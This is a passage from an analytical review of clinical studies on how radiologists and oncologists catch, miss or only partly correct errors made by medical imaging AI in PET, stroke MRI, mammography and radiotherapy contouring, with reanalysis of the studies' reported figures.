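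After each scan, Frood and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask the reader whether the AI had missed any disease or falsely added any. They also checked whether the planted error had made the report worse than the same reader's earlier report without AI.

| Readers | Errors not named in the questionnaire | Reports misled by a false region | Reports misled by an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trainees | 13 of 30 | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
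| 3 junior consultants | 3 of 28 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 3 senior consultants | 3 of 30 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 19 of 88 | 5 of 44 | 3 of 44 |

Readers failed to name the error in 14 of the 44 readings with a false region (32%) and in 5 of the 44 with an omission (11%). But false regions misled readers in only five reports, so in at least nine readings the reader did not mention the false region but was not misled by it. These readers may have recognised the tonsils at once and not thought them worth mentioning. Frood and colleagues also suspect that some readers got tired of filling in questionnaires.

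A false outline that the reader ignored and left out of the report does no harm if doctors only read the report. But if a computer uses the outlines to calculate total tumour volume, which the researchers hope such tools will make practical, it will count the tonsils as cancer unless somebody deletes their outlines.

Trainees were much worse than consultants at naming the AI's errors, and omissions misled only trainees, in three reports. False regions misled the writers of five reports: two by trainees, two by junior consultants and one by a senior consultant. That is too few to show that experience helped, but the senior consultant's report shows that even a senior specialist can accept a false region that is a textbook example of normal uptake.

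The paper's discussion claims that AI assistance never adversely influenced a reader, which conflicts with these eight misled reports. The researchers may have based that claim on quality scores, because independent assessors scored every report and none of the drops in score that the paper explains came from a planted error. The discussion also says that readers identified the planted mistake in more than 90% of cases, but the questionnaires show 69 of 88, or 78%.

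The readers always read each scan without AI first, which may have made the false regions easier to reject when they read it again with AI, even after six weeks. Practice could also explain some of the fall in median reading time, from 15.0 to 13.3 minutes. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company that made the software, acknowledge that a random order would have been better.

Even so, the false regions did not worsen 39 of the 44 reports (89%). Radiologists were much less successful with wrong mammogram categories in Dratsch's experiment, where even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Frood and colleagues did not count a report as misled if the reader had made the same mistake unaided. But we would expect such a gap if recognising a tonsil is easier than redoing a diagnosis.

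### False alarms on stroke MRI

Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, studied the real mistakes of commercial software that marks fresh strokes on diffusion-weighted MRI. Fresh strokes look bright on these scans because water moves less freely than usual through the tissue, but some normal tissue and old damage can look bright too. Radiologists usually tell them apart with an ADC map, a second image calculated from the same scan, on which a fresh stroke looks dark. The software did not use this map, but the readers in the study could see it.

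Five readers examined 250 scans with and without the software, in random order and four weeks apart. Four were trainees in radiology or neurology, and the fifth was a neuroradiologist with four years of experience. Of the 250 scans, 170 showed strokes, most of them chosen because they were small or very recent. The other 80 came from patients with brief stroke-like symptoms but no visible damage. The readers did not know the patients' symptoms.

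| | Software alone | Readers alone | Readers with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.1% | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Specificity | 50.0% | 88.8% | 84.0% |

Readers using the software could clearly tell its correct alarms from its false ones. The software raised false alarms on 40 of the 80 stroke-free scans, while the average reader wrongly reported a stroke on 16% of the 80, or about 13. Even if all of those errors came from believing the software, the reader rejected at least 27 of its 40 false alarms. The software also correctly flagged 160 of the 170 scans with strokes. The average reader missed 16 strokes, and so wrongly dismissed at most 10% of the correct alarms.

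The software misled readers less often than that upper limit suggests. On about 15% of the scans with false alarms, or roughly six per reader, a reader who had correctly cleared the scan alone called it a stroke after seeing the false mark. (The paper reports 42 scans with false alarms, although a specificity of 50% implies 40.) With the software, the average reader also found 27 more strokes.

One reader, a third-year neurology trainee, did much worse than the rest. The trainee's specificity fell from 72.5% to 58.8%, and false marks changed their answer on 26% of the scans that had them. The paper does not report the fall as statistically significant. The trainee also had the highest sensitivity, both with and without the software, so they may simply have been more inclined than the others to call something a stroke.

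Two neuroradiologists also sorted the software's false marks on a larger group of stroke-free patients.

| Location | Distortion where brain meets skull | Normal tissue that looks bright | Old damage that looks bright | Distortion from small bleeds or other disease | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex (brain surface) | 66 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 93 |
| Internal capsule (deep nerve fibres) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
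| Pons (brainstem) | 13 | 4 | 26 | 3 | 0 | 46 |
| Cerebellum | 35 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 38 |
| White matter near the ventricles | 0 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 28 |
| Medulla (brainstem) | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Basal ganglia | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Midbrain (brainstem) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| White matter below the cortex | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 128 | 109 | 48 | 33 | 3 | 321 |

Distortion near the skull caused 40% of the false marks, but these marks rarely misled readers. In the reader study, 19 false marks turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Seven of these were on naturally bright tissue in the internal capsule, and four were on old damage in the pons. Small strokes are common in both places. The readers' knowledge of anatomy may therefore have helped them reject marks in unlikely places but made marks in likely places more convincing.

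There were only nineteen marks, and most of these readers were trainees. More senior doctors who know the patient's symptoms might do better. The hospital's original reports, written by radiologists with access to patients' records, had a specificity of 96.9% in the same patients. That comparison somewhat favors the reports, because the experts who decided which patients had strokes consulted those reports.

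### When software learns anatomy

Developers can build some of what reviewers know into software. An early example is *Location Sensitive Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Segmentation of White Matter Hyperintensities* (Ghafoorian, Karssemeijer and colleagues, 2017). These hyperintensities are bright patches on brain MRI, common in people with diseased small blood vessels. The simplest version of the paper's software classified each point from a small square of the image around it, with no direct information about where in the brain the square was.

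The researchers gave the model eight extra numbers for each point: three coordinates in a standard map of the brain, four distances to landmarks such as the brain's surface and its fluid-filled ventricles, and how often patches occur at that location. This raised the average Dice score from 0.73 to 0.78. In one example, location helped a version that also used a wider area of the scan to stop marking the septum pellucidum, a normal membrane that can look bright. But that version still often marked scarring around small old strokes, a different disease that appears in places where the patches could plausibly occur.

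In *Effect of Anatomic Contextual Information*, Truong, Houri and colleagues (2026) ran the brain metastasis comparison in which organ outlines raised median positive predictive value from 0.50 to 0.77. The outlines showed the brainstem, eyes, lenses, optic nerves and the point where those nerves cross. The researchers then identified what each model's supposed false positives were.

| What the model had marked | Trained on tumours only | Trained on tumours and organs |
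|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue with nothing there to explain the mark | 125 | 31 |
| A spot outside the brain with nothing there to explain it | 49 | 21 |
| A blood vessel | 17 | 13 |
| A lesion in the skull bone | 16 | 18 |
| Something that looked like a tumour, with no other scan to check | 2 | 21 |
| A real tumour that the reference standard lacked | 22 | 47 |
| Total | 231 | 151 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from marks that matched no anatomy or pathology, which fell from 174 to 52. Marks on vessels and skull lesions fell only from 33 to 31. This may be because the training outlines did not include vessels or the skull, and adding a few organs evidently does not teach a model anatomy in general.

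A more direct approach is to penalise software for marking impossible places. Siaulys, Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Validated XAI for Calcified Plaque Segmentation in Coronary CT Angiography*, gave their software a map of the coronary arteries and trained it to minimise

Dice loss + 0.1 × average of (1 − V) × P.

Dice loss is higher when the software's marks overlap less with the reference. P is the predicted probability that a pixel contains calcified plaque, and V is 1 inside an artery and 0 outside. The second part therefore grows when the software predicts plaque outside the arteries.

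The researchers still describe three of the eight false positives in their test set as lying outside the arteries. Another three were tiny spots that even radiologists dispute, and the paper does not account for the other two. The test set had only five patients, so these counts are weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

The penalty for marking plaque outside an artery may be too small to work well. If the formula averages over every pixel of a 512 × 512 image, a confident false mark of 50 pixels adds only 0.1 × 50 / 262,144, or about 0.00002, to the loss. If the slice also contains 100 pixels of real plaque and the software marks them perfectly, the same false mark raises the Dice loss by 0.2, about 10,000 times as much. A larger penalty might work better, but another program drew the map of the arteries, and the researchers did not check it for errors. If the map left out part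 of an artery, a strong penalty would teach the software to ignore real plaque there.

### Are the remaining errors harder to reject?

If better software stops making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder for reviewers to spot. The brain metastasis results support this. Excluding marks that were or might have been real tumours, 84% of the simpler model's errors marked nothing identifiable, compared with 63% for the model that had learned organs. This could matter because, in the stroke study, marks on plausible-looking tissue in plausible places were most likely to mislead readers.

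*Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* seems to show the same pattern in a different tool. Besides the 41 marks that deserved a second look, the tool made 41 definite errors. None lay outside the brain tissue, and 29 were smaller than 5 mm. But the developers describe no special training on organs and had no simpler version to compare the tool with, so these figures can't show that learning anatomy made the errors harder to catch.

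Models still make some obvious errors, and reviewers will probably keep seeing them for a while. The PET program that Heimer and colleagues tested was also trained to recognise organs, yet 58 of its 196 false metastases were normal uptake. Of the 151 supposed false positives from Truong and colleagues' better model, 39 were in the skull or elsewhere outside the brain.

Software can be safer overall even if its errors are harder to catch and reviewers correct a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false marks that have no anatomical or pathological explanation, but only 70% of those on vessels and skull lesions. These rates are invented, but the numbers of marks come from Truong and colleagues. Reviewers would correct 91% of the simpler model's 207 errors and miss about 19. They would correct only 86% of the better model's 83 errors, but miss about 12.

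None of these studies tested this directly by giving the same reviewers the output of both an older and a newer model. Such a test should also count the real findings that reviewers delete. In Truong and colleagues' comparison, the model that had learned organs made 47 marks that were false by the reference standard but turned out to be real tumours, more than twice as many as the simpler model made. A reviewer used to the simpler model's mistakes might delete some of these correct marks.

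## Are false findings caught more often than missed ones?

A false mark shows reviewers where to look, so they should catch false positives more often than missed findings even if the software doesn't influence them in any other way. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) argue in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* that over-reliance on software matters especially when the software misses something, because no alert prompts anyone to look again.

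Software may also make the search worse. A reviewer might stop looking sooner when there are few marks, or notice a tumour but decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. To test this, researchers have to compare how often clinicians find the tumours the software missed when they read the same scans with and without it.

### Why a missing mark reassures

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, made this comparison using older mammography software. They asked 20 British mammogram readers to decide, with CAD, which of 60 women to recall for more tests. Half the women had cancer, and the researchers had picked the cases so that CAD failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers. A different group of 19 readers then judged the same mammograms without CAD.

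| What CAD did | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Missed the cancer and marked something else | 53% | 66% |
| Missed the cancer and marked nothing | 21% | 46% |
| Falsely marked a healthy woman | 92% | 87% |
| Marked nothing on a healthy woman | 94% | 88% |

Readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) did especially badly when a woman had cancer but CAD had marked nothing on her mammogram. False marks on healthy women's mammograms did no visible harm, and the rise from 87% to 92% could be due to chance.

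The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the CAD group also did slightly worse on cancers that CAD had marked, so its readers may have been less inclined to recall women. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap was 9 percentage points on marked cancers and 25 on mammograms with no marks. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When the researchers excluded them, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the women with cancer and no marks, compared with 54% for readers without CAD.

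Readers had some reason to be reassured when CAD marked nothing. Suppose CAD puts at least one mark on 90% of mammograms with cancer and 75% of healthy ones, roughly as it did in an earlier trial that these readers had taken part in. A marked mammogram then multiplies the odds of cancer by 90/75, or 1.2, which is weak evidence. A mammogram with no marks multiplies the odds by 10/25, or 0.4. Readers who relax when they see no marks will usually be right, but they will be wrong when CAD has missed a cancer and they need to find it themselves.

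Readers may not realise that this is happening. CAD missed about 30% of the cancers in the earlier trial and two-thirds in this one. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the difference, and four thought CAD had missed the same share as before. Five thought its marks were more useful because fewer were distracting. Software that misses more cancers can seem better because readers have to deal with every false mark but don't learn about a missed cancer unless somebody finds it.

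Missing marks have had similar effects outside mammography. In the study by Pauling and colleagues, radiologists withdrew fractures they had correctly identified but the tool had not marked. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians more often failed to give needed treatments when the software withheld its prediction.

### Eye tracking with current AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a current product, Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the AI's marks. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and falsely marked 14 healthy women. It was right about the other 32.

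For the 14 cancers the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it. For the healthy women the AI falsely marked, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that false marks pose comparatively little risk to radiologists' judgement, but its results don't really support that, nor do they show that readers catch false findings more often than missed ones. With AI, the median reader correctly judged 39% of the healthy women the AI had falsely marked, the same share as for the cancers it had missed, and recalled the other 61%. The healthy women's mammograms were evidently hard to read, since readers had recalled 79% of these women without AI. With AI, readers became better at judging the falsely marked women and worse at detecting the cancers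 the AI missed.

Surprisingly, readers did better when the AI was wrong, possibly because it displayed a suspicion score with each mark and showed marks with scores as low as 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram with two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it, but with AI only two did. A score of 35% may have reassured readers who were already worried about a spot.

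If low scores reassure readers, high scores on false findings could alarm them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another mammography study, whose researchers suspect that radiologists may give too much weight to the confidence the AI displays. Baltay and colleagues warn that users may also have misunderstood the score they were shown. A score of 0% meant that the AI's prediction was close to its cut-off, but users may have thought it meant the AI was very unlikely to be right.

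The lack of marks elsewhere may have helped too. A reader working alone might worry about three areas in a healthy breast. If the AI marks only one of them, the reader may forget about the other two and then dismiss the marked one after a closer look. The same habit of overlooking unmarked areas leads readers to miss cancers the AI didn't mark, but it gives the right answer when the woman is healthy.

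Another possible explanation is that readers became less willing to recall anyone. They all used the AI in the second round, when they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer in these two groups. This reluctance would produce both changes, whether it came from the AI, practice or something else. A comparison group of readers who read the mammograms twice without AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

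The eye-tracking data are inconclusive. On cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. On false positives, the average pause was 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. Hall reports that Taib and colleagues take this as evidence that readers searched less hard for missed cancers and looked more superficially at false marks. But the first difference is only about one fewer pause every 30 seconds, which seems too small to explain such a large drop in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected had happened in some cases in their own study.

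Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists were more accurate when using AI, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has marked the right areas, but it leaves less time to find a cancer elsewhere.

Taib and colleagues want companies to set their thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They also want companies to avoid adding marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none. Doing both by changing the threshold is hard, since lowering it usually adds marks.

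### When false marks raise suspicion

Other evidence suggests that false marks can mislead readers about as much as missing ones. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) re-examined the trial in which readers had first used CAD. Fifty readers had judged the same mammograms with and without CAD, which made no significant difference to their average performance. The researchers looked at which spots each reader had marked on the mammograms of women with cancer, excluding the cancers that every reader had spotted.

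When CAD falsely marked a spot, readers were 4.9 percentage points more likely to call that spot suspicious than when they saw the same mammogram without CAD. When CAD failed to mark a cancer correctly, readers were 3.7 points less likely to call the cancer suspicious. Correct marks made readers slightly more likely to recognise cancers. CAD had no effect on average because these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

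The analysis also found that in about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot, not the cancer. Most studies would count these recalls as successes, so a false mark can seem to help a reader find a cancer that the reader never noticed.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the most skilled readers may become less suspicious of a borderline spot when it is marked, because they have seen so many false marks. That could be another reason why Taib's readers did better on the falsely marked women.

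The lymphoma experiment doesn't clearly show the expected asymmetry either, since readers left planted false regions unnamed more often than planted omissions.

Whether false findings are caught more often than missed ones can also depend on how researchers score unclear cases. Baltay and colleagues asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with the help of a deliberately mediocre AI. One radiologist and two trainee radiologists judged 23 of the X-rays too ambiguous to call. When the researchers left those 23 out, every AI error that the students accepted was a missed case of arthritis, because the AI had made no false positives on the clearly healthy knees. When they counted the ambiguous X-rays as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false positives, even though the students' answers were the same. The students weren't clinicians, but a study of radiologists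 could have the same problem if many of its cases were borderline.

### Checking another reader's mammograms

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often radiologists corrected each kind of error in the same mammograms. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each acted as first reader for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and drew boxes around anything suspicious. At least one of the researchers worked for Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

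Four other radiologists then reviewed all 220 women as second readers. Each saw the AI's boxes for a random half of the women and the boxes of one of the five radiologists for the rest. They could accept, delete or add boxes, and made the final decision about each breast. The table pools the reviews of AI and human first readers.

| First reader's decision | What the second reader did | Share |
|---|---|---|
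| False positive | Overturned 193 of 394 | 49% |
| Missed cancer | Caught 20 of 52 | 38% |
| Correctly found cancer | Dismissed 13 of 316 | 4% |
| Correctly cleared breast | Turned 55 of 998 into false positives | 6% |

Second readers corrected false positives somewhat more often than missed cancers, as expected from the asymmetry argument. But there were only 52 missed cancers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the readers could tell true findings from false ones, because they were about 12 times as likely to overturn a false positive as a correctly found cancer. They also added 55 new false positives, more than a quarter as many as they removed.

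How often second readers corrected the AI's false positives depended on what it had marked. They corrected 63% of those on macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits that are usually harmless), 46% of those on microcalcifications (fine specks that can be an early sign of cancer), and only 21%, or 9 of 42, of those on harmless masses. Second readers were less likely to correct a false positive on a harmless mass than to catch a missed cancer. The kind of false positive may matter more than whether the error is a false positive or a miss.

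The next table compares the first readers' own results with the final decisions. The paper's abstract presents the final results of AI-first reading as the AI's alone, but its results section reports the AI's own figures separately.

| | AI alone | AI, then second reader | Radiologist alone | Radiologist, then second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
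| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |

Second readers improved the AI's accuracy far more than their colleagues', but the final decisions were still worse when the AI read first. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that threshold it produced many more false positives than they did. The researchers estimate that ordinary screening would lead to 208 recalls per 1,000 screens if the AI read first, and 168 if a radiologist did.

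Sossavi and colleagues also asked whether second readers were more critical of the AI than of other radiologists. After accounting for whether the first reading was right, they found the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. They attribute this to well-judged scepticism about the AI, but its errors may instead have been easier to spot. Of its 304 false marks, 33 were on macrocalcifications and 23 on tissue where two radiologists saw nothing abnormal. The second readers had also read a summary of the AI's common failures before they started.

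### Telling reviewers that a mark came from AI

In a random half of the cases, Sossavi and colleagues told second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a person. The correction rate was 19.1% when second readers knew and 13.6% when they did not.

These rates don't match the paper's table of decisions, in which second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. The researchers seem to have divided the number of corrections by the number of readings instead of the number of errors. Four second readers each reviewed 220 women, making 440 reviews with the first reader's identity disclosed and 440 without. Corrections in 84 of the disclosed reviews and 60 of the others would give rates of 19.1% and 13.6%.

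If that is right, both figures include cases in which the first reader was human. The abstract attributes the increase to disclosing that the first reader was AI, but the comparison can't show how much of it came from those cases. Still, 84 corrections instead of 60 would be a useful gain from adding a label to the screen. Second readers dismissed seven cancers with disclosure and six without it, which is no sign that disclosure made them dismiss more, but the numbers are too small to rule that out.

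### The price of scepticism

Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged, but none that another radiologist had flagged. Most of the 13 were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm.

If the AI was first reader for about half of the readings of cancers, the thirteen dismissals lowered the final sensitivity of AI-first reading by about seven percentage points. That is more than the 5.5-point gap between AI-first reading (85.2%) and human-first reading (90.7%), so the dismissals were enough to change which order had the higher sensitivity.

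A wrongful dismissal rate of 4% can also make review look safer than it is, because most of the correct marks counted may be on cancers that the second reader would have found anyway. The marks that matter most are on cancers the reader would otherwise miss. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) measured how radiologists responded to those marks. Eight radiologists read 300 sets of mammograms with and without CAD. Sixty-six of the sets contained cancers that had been missed in ordinary practice.

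On average, CAD correctly marked 13 cancers that a radiologist had overlooked when reading alone. The radiologist acted on 3.75 of those marks and ignored the other 9.25, or 71%. Sensitivity therefore rose only from 55% to 61%, while the average number of women recalled rose from 76 to 86.

Radiologists might understandably learn to ignore CAD. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites an early study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, Nishikawa and colleagues estimated that a radiologist might have to read several thousand screening mammograms before finding CAD useful, because it so rarely points out a cancer the radiologist has missed. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer of the correct marks. The wariness that helps experts reject false marks may therefore also lead them to miss some cancers.

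Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that software could emphasise the marks most likely to be cancer and hide or label those that are very probably harmless. This might help readers reject more false marks without rejecting more correct ones.

Today's AI is much more accurate than CAD, but radiologists may still give its marks too little weight. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers a trial in which two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently. It compares how often the trial's discussion panel recalled women, depending on which of the three had flagged the mammogram.

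| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

When only one reader had flagged a mammogram, the panel recalled the woman about three times as often if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. Yet it found twice as many cancers among the women flagged only by the AI. When two readers had flagged the mammogram, the panel recalled more women if both were radiologists than if one was the AI, but it found 9 cancers in the first group and 61 in the second.

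Dembrower and colleagues emphasise that 22% of the women recalled after only the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist did. That comparison is weak evidence that the panel was too sceptical of the AI, because a panel that recalls only its most suspicious cases will tend to find cancer in a larger share of them, whoever flagged them. The total numbers of cancers are stronger evidence, because the groups were nearly the same size and the panel found more cancers in the AI's groups despite recalling fewer women.

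Even so, the figures don't show how many of the 1,800 women the panel did not recall after an AI-only flag had cancer. The researchers planned to look for cancers found later. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they also acknowledge the panel may not have distrusted the AI, because the signs it picks up may be less obvious to a radiologist. One woman the panel did recall after an AI-only flag had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node.

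In a British study, Google, the NHS and Imperial College London tested AI on about 115,000 mammograms from five screening centres, with doctors settling disagreements between readers. The Croatian news site tportal's *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka* reports 93 cases in which the AI correctly identified cancer and the doctors overruled it, often because they were unsure how it had reached its conclusion. The rate of wrongful dismissal cannot be calculated without knowing how many correct warnings the doctors accepted.

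*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Thirty-three said they trusted it when it agreed with their own reading, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Gaube's experiment suggests that radiologists may follow AI advice more than these answers imply. But if these radiologists do disregard the software whenever it disagrees with them, it can't help them find a bleed they have missed.

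## Is a noticed error fully corrected?

A radiologist who deletes a false tumour from a healthy kidney has corrected the mistake completely. When clinicians adjust a misplaced outline, they can leave part of the error in place because they anchor on the AI's version. The OSAIRIS researchers found signs of this, but a count of removed errors doesn't measure how much of each error remains.

If an edge starts e millimetres from where it belongs, and the reviewer removes a share c of that distance, the remaining error is

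e × (1 − c).

For a false region, c is 1 if the reviewer deletes it and 0 if they leave it. For a boundary error, c can also fall between 0 and 1, or be negative if the reviewer moves the edge the wrong way.

### Adjusting the target in bladder radiotherapy

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured this share in radiotherapy for bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so some centres take a new scan at each session and adjust the treatment target to fit it. Software drafts the new target and a physician corrects it.

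The researchers chose ten treatment sessions, each with an early scan and a later one. Each early scan already had an approved target outline, which three programs transferred to the later scan. Two stretched the outline to fit, guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum, and the third copied it unchanged. Thirteen physicians then adjusted the transferred outlines, with the early scan available for comparison. They adjusted each program's outlines in a separate sitting and did not know which program had produced them.

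The researchers scored 13 short sections of the target's edge where the two stretching programs disagreed by more than 5 mm. They chose sections near bones and other landmarks so they could work out where the edge belonged. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the program whose edge was further from the true one before the physician's corrections was still further from it afterward.

That result shows that the starting outline mattered, but not how much. For example, a physician who removed 90% of every error would reduce errors of 10 mm and 3 mm to 1 mm and 0.3 mm. The outline that started worse would still end up worse every time, but the difference would be too small to matter. The researchers therefore also estimated how much of the starting error remained after editing.

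| | Share of the error removed | What remains of a 10 mm error |
|---|---|---|
| Most thorough physician | 57% | 4.3 mm |
| Average | 30% | 7.0 mm |
| Least thorough physician | None | About 10 mm |

The paper's abstract instead says that physicians removed 16% to 50% of the error on average, which would leave 5 to 8.4 mm of a 10 mm displacement. The two sets of figures don't match, but in both, the average physician left at least half of the error uncorrected.

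In 119 of the 169 comparisons, the physicians reacted to the larger error by moving the worse outline further than the better one, but they didn't move it far enough. Experience helped a little. Physicians with at least two years of contouring removed about 12 or 13 percentage points more of the error than those with less, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

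### Anchoring or reasonable trust?

Some of the remaining error might come from poor visibility rather than anchoring. The target included tissue that could contain microscopic cancer, so its edge didn't always follow a border the physicians could see. But poor visibility alone should scatter the corrected edges on both sides of the true position, whereas they tended to stay on the side where the software had put them.

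The rest of the outline shows the same pull. The true position of the edge there was unknown, so the researchers compared the two outlines that the same physician produced by editing the output of each stretching program. If the starting point made no difference, the two should have matched, but about 75% of the original gap remained. The gaps were typically small, about 1.8 mm before editing, and a busy physician could reasonably leave many of them alone.

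It can also be sensible to give the software's outline some weight. Suppose a physician's own estimate of the edge is typically wrong by s millimetres and the software's by t, and the two make their errors independently. The most accurate compromise gives the software a weight of

s² / (s² + t²).

The physicians behaved as if this weight were about 0.7. That would be right if their own errors were typically about 1.5 times as large as the software's. It might be reasonable for the whole outline, since the programs mostly agreed closely. But the researchers had chosen the 13 stretches because at least one program was badly wrong there, so the physicians needed to trust it much less in those places than elsewhere. To do that, they had to recognize where the software had failed, which was also the difficulty with the wrong diagnoses.

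Asking more people to edit the outline may not help much. When the researchers combined all 13 physicians' versions into a consensus, about 62% of the software's error remained. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but these physicians all started from the same wrong outline and erred in the same direction.

The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because the study took place at one hospital and the physicians adjusted an unusually difficult target in places the researchers had selected for large errors.

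### Editing compared with drawing by hand

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025), Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues had two radiation oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outline the prostate and nearby organs by hand on CT scans. Two months later, the same oncologists edited a commercial program's outlines of the same patients. The researchers compared both versions with a consensus drawn by three experts for 25 patients.

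The table shows the results for the prostate. The edge distance is the distance from one outline within which 95% of the points on the other lie, so a smaller distance is better.

| Prostate outline | Dice, first oncologist | Dice, second oncologist | Edge distance, first oncologist | Edge distance, second oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.74 | 0.74 | 9.7 mm | 9.7 mm |
| Software, then edited | 0.81 | 0.80 | 8.3 mm | 11.8 mm |
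| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 | 5.8 mm | 5.4 mm |

Editing closed about two-thirds of the gap between the software's outline and the oncologist's own, as measured by Dice overlap. The edge distance, however, hardly improved for the first oncologist and got worse for the second, whose edits improved the overlap but left some parts of the edge further from the oncologist's own outline than before.

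The oncologists had already outlined these patients by hand, which should have made the editing easier, so practice can't explain why the edited outlines were worse. The edited outlines were about as good as the hand-drawn ones, or slightly better, for the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, where the edges are clear and the software made smaller errors. Incomplete correction seems to be mainly a problem for hard-to-see structures, which are also where the software needs the most correction.

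Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have known the edited outlines were imperfect and judged them good enough. Leaving the remaining errors would be a reasonable use of their time if they were right about which errors were harmless. This explanation is less convincing for the bladder study, in which the physicians were asked to reproduce the earlier outline.

### Evidence that the bias is small

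Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, looked for the same bias in pelvic CT and did not detect it. Their software was older than most of the tools in this report and fitted outlines from previous patients to the new scan. Oncologists drew four kinds of structure by hand in six patients and also edited the software's outlines. Four of the oncologists later judged whether each outline was acceptable or needed correcting, without knowing whether it had been drawn by hand or edited from the software's version.

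| | Hand-drawn version acceptable | Hand-drawn version needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Edited version acceptable | 81 | 8 |
| Edited version needs correcting | 4 | 3 |

The difference slightly favoured the edited outlines but was not significant (p = 0.39). The statistical test ignores the 84 pairs in which both versions got the same verdict, so the result depends on only 12 pairs. At least ten of those 12 would have had to favour the same version for the difference to be significant. If editing did leave a bias, and the edited outline was the worse one in 70% of pairs with different verdicts, a test on 12 such pairs would detect it only about one time in four. Casati and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a bias their sample was too small to reveal.

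Another problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the judges could only accept or reject the outlines. Someone who stops editing when an outline looks acceptable will probably still find it acceptable a few months later, even if it is 4 mm out. The same objection applies to *A dual deep neural network for auto-delineation in cervical cancer radiotherapy*, which also concludes from doctors' acceptance rates that automatic outlines did no harm.

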